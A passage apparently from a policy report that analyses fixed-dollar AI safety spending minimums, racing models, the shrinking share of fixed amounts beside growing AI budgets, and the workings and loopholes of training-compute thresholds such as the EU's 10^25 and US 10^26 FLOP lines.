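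Gan proves that the racing threshold rises with the number of developers. To show that developers also race faster as their number rises, he must further assume that a month of delay prevents more danger when developers are moving faster. This assumption holds in his baseline but not for every set of inputs. The table gives his baseline results, assuming that the industry's danger at any given common speed is the same for any number of developers.

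| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One common rule on speed for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers depend heavily on the calibration. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose *κ* so that three developers would use half their compute for research. Developers in the model also lose nothing by taking compute from customers, so the model probably exaggerates how hard they would race.

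The result also depends on whether each new developer adds its own danger or shares a fixed total. If each adds its own, developers may race more slowly once there are more than three. The total chance of catastrophe still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five, but Gan shows this numerically and does not prove it in general.

A safety minimum high enough to make these developers spend more on safety would help, but they would offset part of the benefit by speeding up capability research. In one of Gan's calculations, every developer's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute. Developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. In another, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if developers kept their old speed, but they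 speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. A $20 million minimum would have no such effects, because 5 percent of a leading developer's compute already costs far more.

### Do rivals slow down too?

A binding minimum would do more good if rivals responded by becoming more careful. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. A legal minimum could make that commitment credible.

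Gan is less optimistic. In his model, when *N* developers are nearly level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer has without it, which is 3 times with three developers and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Even when one of three developers almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

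Jensen and colleagues suggest that how closely matched the rivals are may matter as much as how many there are. They calculated what two developers would do if one could buy computing power at a discount. A large enough discount made disaster almost impossible, because the other developer could no longer compete and the favored one could concentrate on safety. A small discount sometimes increased the danger, because the favored developer's models became more powerful faster than it could make them safe. These results come from computed examples in which neither developer can leave the market.

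### What fewer developers would cost

The argument for fewer developers leaves out much of what other developers contribute to safety. Competitors can find flaws that a developer missed or preferred not to publicize. Suppose each developer has a 50 percent chance of discovering and publishing a particular flaw in a common training method. The flaw would go unpublished about 3 percent of the time with five developers and 25 percent of the time with two. The real difference is probably smaller, since developers use similar methods and may share blind spots.

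Small developers can also matter more to outside safety research than their size suggests. For example, a $20 million minimum could end the Allen Institute's open-model project unless its existing research counted toward the minimum. Researchers outside the large companies would then lose some of the few models they can examine completely.

Open publication could slow the race. Gan proves that if any number of developers all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

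With fewer developers, each would also have more power. A government that depended on two companies for advanced AI might hesitate to suspend an unsafe model from one of them, because it would then depend on the other. Employees who objected to their company's safety practices would have fewer other developers to work for. These drawbacks would be hard to weigh against a lower chance of catastrophe, and none of the racing models includes this tradeoff.

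Too few developers may enter the market even without a minimum. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, but may also lead them to wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. An entry barrier would make the waiting worse, and everyone would learn less about which systems are safe.

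### What an entry barrier would do to safety

An entry barrier reduces the danger most clearly in models where all developers are equally strong. In Gan's baseline, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer firms would also mean less danger if total resources stayed the same.

A fixed minimum, however, mostly keeps out small developers. In the simple race above, the leader's safety depends only on its advantage over the runner-up, so removing the weakest of three or more teams doesn't affect it. Removing that team would help only if it might later have caught up, but then it might also have been the team with the best ideas about safety.

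If every developer can cause a disaster independently, closing a small one reduces the total risk. In the example at the start of this section, the risk would fall from 10.9 percent to 1 percent if the small developer closed, compared with about 6 percent if it stayed and spent the extra money. But the same reasoning would justify closing any developer, so the reduction in risk has to be weighed against what the developer contributes.

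The effect is less clear for companies that adapt other developers' models. If the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model leaves, the product disappears along with its risks. In Tsoy's model, each remaining agency has more sales to protect when a rival leaves. With the numbers used earlier and access fees held constant, going from three agencies to two makes a small cost reduction worth about 18 percent more to each remaining agency. But total sales fall by about 14 percent, which could give the supplier less reason to invest in safety. If two agencies merged instead, they would have less reason to compete on safety because they would no longer gain by taking customers from each other.

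A $20 million minimum is therefore a poor way to slow a race among the leaders, because it would rarely remove any of them. Its safety benefits would have to come from improving precautions at small developers or closing dangerous ones. A speed limit on all developers would slow the race far more. In Gan's baseline, it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent with all three developers still in business.

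## How fast does a fixed amount shrink beside growing budgets?

Each time a developer's budget doubles, a fixed amount falls to half its previous share of that budget. In AI, a doubling has recently taken between five and 15 months, depending on the measure.

Let *F* be the required amount, *B*₀ the developer's budget today and *g* the factor by which the budget grows each year. After *t* years, the fixed amount takes up a share of

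*F*/(*B*₀*g*ᵗ).

If a budget grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed minimum's share of it halves every time the budget doubles, which takes ln 2/ln *g* years. The halving time doesn't depend on the size of the minimum or the starting budget. A legislature that doubled the minimum from $20 million to $40 million would therefore offset only one halving.

The rule stops requiring extra spending once a developer's budget reaches *F*/*s*, where *s* is the share it already spends on safety. This takes ln(*F*/(*sB*₀))/ln *g* years. A developer with a $100 million budget and a 5 percent safety share reaches that point when its budget has quadrupled, which takes 2.4 years at 77 percent growth.

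A fixed minimum takes up a larger share of a budget when the budget shrinks. If a start-up loses an investor and cuts its budget from $400 million to $200 million, a $20 million minimum goes from 5 to 10 percent of the budget, just when the company can least afford it.

### How fast AI spending grows

The 77 percent comes from the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. After the first quarter of 2026, their plans for the year totaled about $725 billion, which Tom's Hardware put at 77 percent more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the plans at $720 billion to $740 billion by late October, so the growth rate had hardly changed. At that rate, a fixed amount's share of this spending halves every 1.2 years.

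Capital spending pays for buildings, power equipment and chips that last for years, and the four companies use much of this to serve cloud customers or run their own products, so it isn't the same as a research budget. A developer that rents its chips might have a large research budget and very little capital spending.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is a closer guide, though it also includes the cost of serving customers. This spending quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Gan, who cites these figures, calls them a fast case because few developers grew as quickly.

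Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

| What is growing | Factor per year | Time for a fixed amount's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending of the four companies | 1.77 | 1.2 years |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months |
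| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4 | 6 months |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 | 5 months |

The last row is the least certain guide to a developer's whole budget because it covers only the largest training runs, not smaller experiments. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold annual growth, so the halving time would be about 4.6 to 6 months.

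These rates probably can't last. Developers have been training their models for longer each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, and Epoch AI says this gets harder as their share of it grows.

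However, investors do not expect a sudden stop. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data center companies could make capital investments of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. If the estimate covers the same four companies, that total would be about 59 percent more than in 2026, and the halving time would lengthen to 1.5 years.

### Dollars and chip-hours after three years

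As chips improve, a fixed number of dollars buys more compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, somewhat faster than the 40 percent that Bengio and colleagues used.

In this example, a developer spends its entire $400 million research budget on compute, at $2 a chip-hour. Its budget grows 3.5-fold a year, in line with training costs, and the price of compute falls at the rate Epoch AI's figure implies. The table counts all compute in hours on one of today's chips.

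| | Today | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $400 million | $17.2 billion |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| Compute the budget buys | 200 million chip-hours | 28.4 billion chip-hours |
| Compute that $20 million buys | 10 million chip-hours | 33 million chip-hours |
| Share of the budget that $20 million takes | 5% | 0.12% |
| Cost of 10 million chip-hours | $20 million | $6 million |
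| Share of all compute that 10 million chip-hours take | 5% | 0.035% |

The dollar minimum buys more than three times as much safety compute as it did at the start, even though its share of the budget has fallen by a factor of 43. The compute minimum provides no more safety compute than it did at the start, and its share has fallen by a factor of more than 140. By then, a 5 percent floor would require $858 million.

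A small developer might prefer the compute minimum for the same reason. If its budget stayed at $40 million for the three years, a $20 million minimum would still be half of the budget, but the cost of 10 million chip-hours would fall from half of the budget to 15 percent.

By contrast, a fixed amount pays for fewer people as salaries rise. If the pay of safety researchers rose by 10 percent a year, the $20 million that covers 40 people today would cover 30 in three years. A developer under a dollar minimum would therefore have some reason to shift its safety spending from people to chips, whether or not that made the work better.

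### OpenAI's 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge was a fixed amount that excluded any chips OpenAI secured later, but people can easily mistake it for a share.

Much of the coverage left out this detail. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the new team had "20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases.

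If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 compute through July 2027, and its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the pledge would cover 8 percent of the total after one year, 1.3 percent after three, and 0.5 percent at the end. The growth rate is Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. OpenAI's compute probably grew faster, so the true shares may be lower.

OpenAI seems not to have met even this shrinking commitment. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

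Fortune's report does not quite prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. The company had promised the compute to the problem, not only to this team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. It also had three years left. But the announcement did not state the quantity in chips or chip-hours, so nobody outside the company could check how much OpenAI had delivered. For a fixed quantity to be as easy to verify as its supporters expect, a law would have to state the number.

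### A trucking minimum from the 1980s

Since 1985, trucking companies that carry ordinary freight between US states for hire have had to have at least $750,000 of insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, to pay for injuries and damage. The amount goes back to the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, according to FreightWaves' *Raising the trucking insurance minimum is overdue*, and has not changed in the four decades since it took effect.

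The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates these companies, calculated in a report to Congress (2026) that the minimum would have had to reach $2.19 million by 2024 to keep up with consumer prices excluding food and energy, or $3.73 million to keep up with medical prices. By 2024, the $750,000 was therefore worth about $257,000 in 1985 money by the first measure and $151,000 by the second.

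FMCSA noted in an earlier report that Congress had expected the government to periodically review and adjust the amount. The agency took a first step toward an increase in November 2014 and received almost 2,200 comments. It dropped the effort in June 2017 because it lacked data on costs and benefits, and had not resumed it by early 2026. Insurers keep their claims data private, and many lawsuits end in confidential settlements. Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* reports that the agency has asked for the data without success.

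People disagree about whether the decline did much harm. OOIDA (2020), an association of truckers who own their vehicles, argued that the existing minimum covers 99.9 percent of damages. A group of freight companies that wants a higher minimum examined 8,692 settlements by its members and found that 42 percent of the money would have exceeded $750,000 of coverage. The two sides are probably counting different things. A government-funded study in 2013 found that fewer than 1 percent of crashes exceed the minimums, but those few crashes can account for much of the money.

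Most heavy trucks are also insured for more than the law requires. Data from two of the ten largest trucking insurers showed that only 6.5 percent of policies for heavy trucks were for less than $1 million. The legal minimum still matters for the companies that would otherwise buy the least insurance, and an old minimum for safety spending would still matter for the AI developers that would otherwise spend the least.

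The trucking case is more useful as a warning about how fast a fixed minimum can shrink than as evidence of how well either kind of minimum works, because trucking insurance compensates victims, while a safety spending minimum is supposed to prevent harm. Consumer prices rose by 2.8 percent a year, so the trucking minimum took 39 years to lose two-thirds of its value. If a budget grows by 77 percent a year, a fixed amount loses two-thirds of its share of that budget in less than two years. In the two and a half years that FMCSA spent on its failed attempt to raise the trucking minimum, the share would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

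A legislature could write increases into the law. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that a House bill would raise the minimum in trucking to $5 million and then tie it to inflation. An amount tied to inflation would fall far behind AI budgets. At 2.8 percent a year, $20 million would grow to only $21.7 million in three years. At 77 percent a year, it would reach $111 million, more than the entire budget of a developer that had stayed at $100 million. Scheduled increases that keep up with the largest developers would therefore take a growing share of the budgets of developers that do not grow.

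### When the amount is enough

A falling share does no harm if the necessary safety work stays the same. The study of whether a model helps untrained people make a pathogen needs about 290 participants per group, whatever the developer's budget. If all the necessary tests cost $15 million, $20 million pays for them whether the company's budget is $400 million or $40 billion.

Some work stays the same size as the number of users grows. To estimate how often AI agents break their instructions, a developer can examine a random sample of 10,000 tasks. The estimate is about equally precise whether the agents perform a million tasks a day or 100 million.

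The cost of stopping the violations, by contrast, grows with use, because the developer has to check every task. If agents do something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks a day produce 100 incidents and 100 million produce 10,000. OpenAI's monitoring costs grow with use in this way. A large enough developer spends $20 million on monitoring alone, so a minimum of that size no longer requires it to fund any other safety research.

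Safety work can also need more compute as models grow. One kind of safety experiment might take a thousandth of the compute needed to train the newest model. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a fixed quantity of compute that covered 50 of these experiments this year would cover 10 next year and two the year after. A fixed dollar amount would pay for about 15 and then four, because compute gets cheaper. A constant share of a compute budget that grew as fast as training compute would cover 50 every year.

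If all the safety work is computation, a fixed dollar amount can keep up as long as the work grows by no more than 49 percent a year. A fixed quantity of compute can't keep up with any growth unless researchers find more efficient methods.

### Does safety research depend on the share?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan assumes that how fast a developer learns about safety depends on the share of its compute it devotes to safety research, so a developer with ten times the compute and the same share learns no faster. Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces the danger, so the assumption makes sense if stronger models are harder to make safe and the experiments have to grow with them.

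Judging a fixed minimum by its share of the budget makes less sense for research that carries over from small models to large ones. A method for detecting deception might take a million chip-hours to develop, and if it also worked on the next model, the developer would not have to repeat that work. But with ten times the compute, a developer could investigate more methods.

In Gan's scenario, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer also learns from studying the models it has already released. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share *s*. Compared with a 5 percent share, monthly learning is

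½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so it grows eightfold over the 18 months of the race. A fixed quantity that starts at 5 percent of compute ends at 0.6 percent. Monthly learning falls much less over the same period, by about a third.

Gan also tests the opposite assumption, in which the half that uses compute depends on the amount of compute. The table uses his equations to compare a constant share with a fixed amount under both assumptions. It gives the chance of catastrophe when research on stronger models always gets half of all compute and any compute taken from safety goes to customers.

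| | Constant 5% share | Fixed quantity, 5% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learning depends on the share | 75% | about 83% |
| Learning depends on the amount | 59% | 75% |

The left column contains Gan's own results, and the right column follows from his equations. The constant share does better in both rows because it provides more compute at every point after the start. Its advantage is larger when the amount matters, because the developer then benefits from all the extra compute. The main difference between the rows is that a fixed quantity produces steady progress if the amount matters and slowing progress if the share does.

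No one has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and the percentages come from a hypothetical scenario in which the danger is very high. Without that measurement, a legislature could still conclude that a fixed amount is the weaker rule for a growing developer, but not that 5 percent is enough.

A safety target may require a certain amount of safety knowledge by a certain date, and neither a fixed amount of spending nor a fixed share of the budget guarantees that. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example with a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Without safety knowledge, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. At the rate of learning in the scenario above, this would take nearly four years with a constant 5 percent share. With a fixed amount, it would take more than six years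 if the rate of learning depended on safety's share of the budget.

Gan's results also give a reason to let the share fall. Knowledge a developer gains early reduces all later danger, and early safety work takes less away from customers because the models are weaker and there is less compute to give up. In the best schedule he found for his main case, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent, the lowest share he allows, by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. The chance of catastrophe with this schedule is 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for a constant share that takes as much away from customers.

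A fixed quantity equal to a third of the developer's starting compute would follow a path similar to Gan's schedule, falling to about 6 percent of its compute after 15 months, when the schedule reaches 5 percent. A declining share can therefore be good policy if it starts high enough. But a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 came to about $7.4 billion a year, and a minimum that high would close every small developer it covered.

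## Do compute thresholds exempt the right developers?

A high compute threshold exempts universities and start-ups when a legislature first sets it. But if the threshold stays fixed, cheaper chips bring more small developers over it each year, and better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so more of these models fall below it.

The two best-known thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their safety tests and security measures to the government.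 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why legislators use training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best first filter available for finding models that need a closer look. One reason is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. For most language models, a good approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would know in advance that the model would stay under a 10^26 line, and that another 4 trillion tokens would take it over.

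Outsiders can check the compute figure from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Cloud companies already count each customer's chip-hours to bill for them, so a regulator could estimate the compute without seeing the model or its data. Tests of a model's abilities are harder to use as a threshold. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that nobody can run these tests until the model exists, and that evaluators who choose different tests can reach different conclusions.

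Training compute is also a rough guide to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. A lower loss usually means better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these three links is tight. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5.

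Finally, compute is expensive, so a high threshold should cover only rich developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, which would put them out of reach of academic groups and start-ups. Regulators could then concentrate on five to ten companies, for which compliance would be a small fraction of development costs. But a fixed threshold will eventually cover small developers too, and a $20 million spending minimum would be a much larger fraction of their costs.

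### How many models are above each line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and that no known model was above the American threshold of 10^26. By late 2026, EconoTimes was reporting that the leading models used about 10^27 FLOP, ten times that threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90 percent ranges). It also forecasts that about 15 models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest model in 2026 uses 10^27 FLOP, about 15 of that year's models should therefore be above 10^26, though the uncertainty around that figure is wide.

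There are fewer developers than models, since one company may train several. Developers are hard to count exactly because many keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI looks for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at well-known companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and ByteDance. To find others, it searches for models that score at least as well on standard tests as the weakest models known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4. A high score suggests but doesn't prove that a model is above the threshold, because a newer model may have reached that score with less compute.

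In 2017, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues later counted over 200. If a legislature had set its threshold at 10^23 FLOP in 2017 to single out the most advanced systems, it would now be regulating a large part of the industry.

### When a small developer crosses the line

Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP training run cost about $70 million in 2024, and a 10^25 FLOP run $7 million. They assumed that a developer could rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic, and they left out the cost of staff and experiments. They cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which is growth of 39 percent a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 49 percent a year. The table applies both rates to the $70 million.

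| | Cost of 10^26 FLOP at 39 percent a year | Cost at 49 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $97 million | $104 million |
| 2024 | $70 million | $70 million |
| 2026 | $36 million | $32 million |
| 2028 | $19 million | $14 million |
| 2030 | $10 million | $6 million |

Market prices don't fall this smoothly. A developer may have to pay much more when chips are scarce, and the run still costs $56 million at the $2 a chip-hour assumed earlier. But the run probably costs between a third and three-fifths as much in 2026 as it did in 2023.

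The burden on the smallest covered developer therefore rises over time. The following figures assume that a developer spends a tenth of its research budget on its largest training run and that costs fall at the faster rate. In 2024, the smallest developer that could reach 10^26 FLOP had a research budget of $700 million, and a $20 million minimum would have been 2.9 percent of it. In 2026, a budget of about $320 million is enough, and the minimum would be about 6 percent of it. In 2028, the minimum would be 14 percent of a $140 million budget.

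Compute thresholds could also cover academic and non-profit projects. The Allen Institute's open-model project has a budget of $30 million a year. It could pass 10^25 FLOP today for little more than a tenth of that, and 10^26 in 2030 for between a fifth and a third. If it passed 10^26, a $20 million rule with that threshold would apply to it.

California's SB 1047 partly addressed this problem with a second test, which required a training cost above $100 million. On the figures above, a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost too little to meet that test from 2024 onward.

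### When a dangerous model stays below it

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2024, an equally capable model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2024 model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the 2026 model could too, but its training compute would be far below the American threshold.

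A developer can also start from an existing model. In distillation, it trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train V3. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. They estimate that model expansion, which adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, saves 20 to 76 percent. With a 76 percent saving, a model that would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch takes 0.96 × 10^26 and falls below the threshold.

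They recommend that regulators adjust for these savings. A model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to distill might then count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This would keep some dangerous models from being exempted, but it would also cover a start-up that had spent about $6 million on the run. The estimates of the savings are also uncertain, because they come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

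A model's abilities also depend on the compute it uses after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and can do much better than a model that replies at once. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, these answers would cost $1 to $10 each. A criminal trying to break into a bank could easily pay that, even though it is too much for a free chatbot.

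Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning models could undermine the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. He cited reports that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, was producing smaller gains. Training compute has kept growing since then, but he was right that a model's rank by training compute can differ from its rank by ability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

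This also affects how a law should count compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to a model's compute, and at most about 14 percent for the large models they knew of. That advice is outdated because post-training has become a much larger part of the work. The EU's law counts all the training that improves a model before its release, which is harder to measure but leaves less out.

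Specialized models are the hardest for compute thresholds to cover. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that their capabilities depend more on the quality of the data. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. But Pistillo and colleagues report that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and stay exempt up to 10^26 FLOP by including enough other data that the training set was not primarily biological. A much lower threshold for all models would close this gap but would also cover a great many university laboratories.

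### Why moving the line doesn't solve this

Raising a threshold exempts more small developers, but it also exempts more models that are dangerous. Lowering it does the reverse. For example, the model from 2024 that could help someone make a pathogen cost $70 million to train. By 2026, under the assumptions above, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for about $3.5 million.

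A regulator would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering such models, and the rule would then apply to any developer that can spend $3.5 million on a training run. Raising the threshold to 2.2 × 10^26 instead would keep the rule limited to developers that can spend $70 million on a run, but it would exempt models trained with up to 20 times the compute needed for the dangerous ability.

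Better training methods and cheaper chips both widen this gap, but better methods also make a 10^26 FLOP model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips leave the danger of such a model unchanged and only let more developers build one. They also list good reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that the models just above it are harmless, or better defenses against misuse.

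A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest existing model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that the number of models above such a threshold would stay roughly constant, at about seven a year within a factor of three of the largest and about 15 within a factor of ten. With a fixed threshold, Epoch AI says, regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

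A compute threshold that rises with the largest model's compute would keep the regulator's workload steady, but whether it covered a model would depend on how that model compared with others. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest model's compute, which rises from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The threshold then rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model becomes exempt because a competitor trained a larger one, although the developer's model is as dangerous as before.

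### Two critics and the replies to them

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a detailed case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and thinks that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. She also objects that they don't account for the many ways to improve a model without increasing its training FLOP.

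Heim and Koessler accept some of this but reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine, and developers to be able to drop the precautions if the examination shows that a model is safe. The EU's law already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above 10^25 FLOP, and lets the Commission designate a dangerous model below that threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and says governments should be able to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as change the number.

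This is a good defense of a compute threshold for reporting and testing, but a poor defense of one for a $20 million spending minimum. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that the cruder the measure, the less expensive and easier to reverse the duties that depend on it should be. If a regulator examines a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time and perhaps the price of an audit. If the law mistakenly requires $20 million of spending, a developer with a $320 million budget may lose 6 percent of it, and can't recover the money if the model is found to be harmless a year later.

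In the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to reduce their compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. Some American banking rules also depend on size, but he notes that banks generally want to grow. He mentions an open model from Cohere that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

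He concludes that both ways of managing a threshold fail. If regulators keep raising it, it covers only the largest companies, which he thinks already take safety seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without regulation. If regulators leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would rather adapt existing laws and develop voluntary testing standards, though he would accept a requirement to report the very largest training runs.

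His second conclusion fits the numbers well. His point about incentives is weaker for the leading developers, which have mostly used their savings to train stronger models instead of cheaper ones. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year even as methods improved. Heim and Koessler also suggest that governments may want to regulate companies that already test their models, to check the companies' claims and make sure every frontier developer runs the tests. But a spending minimum that covered only the largest companies would add nothing if Ball is right that they already do this work.

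### Stopping just short of the line

A spending minimum gives a developer a new reason to stay below a compute threshold, because exceeding it by a single operation can trigger the full spending requirement. This makes the threshold a notch, like the one in China's InnoCom program, although firms there wanted to be above it.

Let *T* be the threshold and *W* the amount of compute the developer would use if there were no rule, both in units of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer stops at *T*, it has a weaker model and gives up some profit. Suppose the lost profit, in millions of dollars, is

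5(*W* − *T*)².

The developer stays at the threshold if this loss is less than *F*, the cost of the duty. With *T* = 10 and *F* = 20, it stays whenever *W* is between 10 and 12. A developer that wanted 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would lose $5 million by stopping at 10^26, so it stops and saves a net $15 million. One that wanted 1.3 × 10^26 would lose $45 million by stopping, so it trains the larger model and pays for the duty. As a result, nobody trains a model between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and an unusually large number of models are at the threshold.

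The affected range grows with the square root of the cost of crossing the threshold. A $500,000 audit holds back only developers that want up to 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. If crossing it commits a developer to spending $20 million a year for three years, the range extends to 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP.

A developer that already spends $15 million on safety would have to spend only another $5 million, so it would stay below the threshold only if it wanted to train with less than 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. One that already spends more than $20 million has no reason to stay below. The notch therefore deters the developers that spend least on safety from training larger models. Keeping their models smaller might make the public slightly safer, but these developers would also escape the spending requirement meant for them.

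The effect on a growing developer would be brief. If its training compute rises fivefold a year, it goes from 1.0 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. A company whose compute hardly grows could stay below the threshold for years.

### What firms do at other thresholds

French labor law has a similar notch at 50 employees, where firms take on many additional duties, such as setting up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found bunching, with far more firms just under 50 employees than a smooth distribution would predict and a sharp drop at 50.

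They fitted a model to these data and estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages can't fully adjust, and at 1.3 percent if they can. Most of that loss comes from features of the French labor market that have little to do with AI, so its size doesn't carry over to AI developers, but the firms' behavior might. Some of the firms may have understated their staff instead of holding back from hiring, and an AI developer could understate its compute in the same way.

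Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found related behavior in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*. American regulators had postponed the internal-control requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. The companies that benefited from the delay invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings than similar companies that had no such reason to stay small. A company can apparently make real sacrifices to remain exempt, and some of the methods are much easier than shrinking the business.

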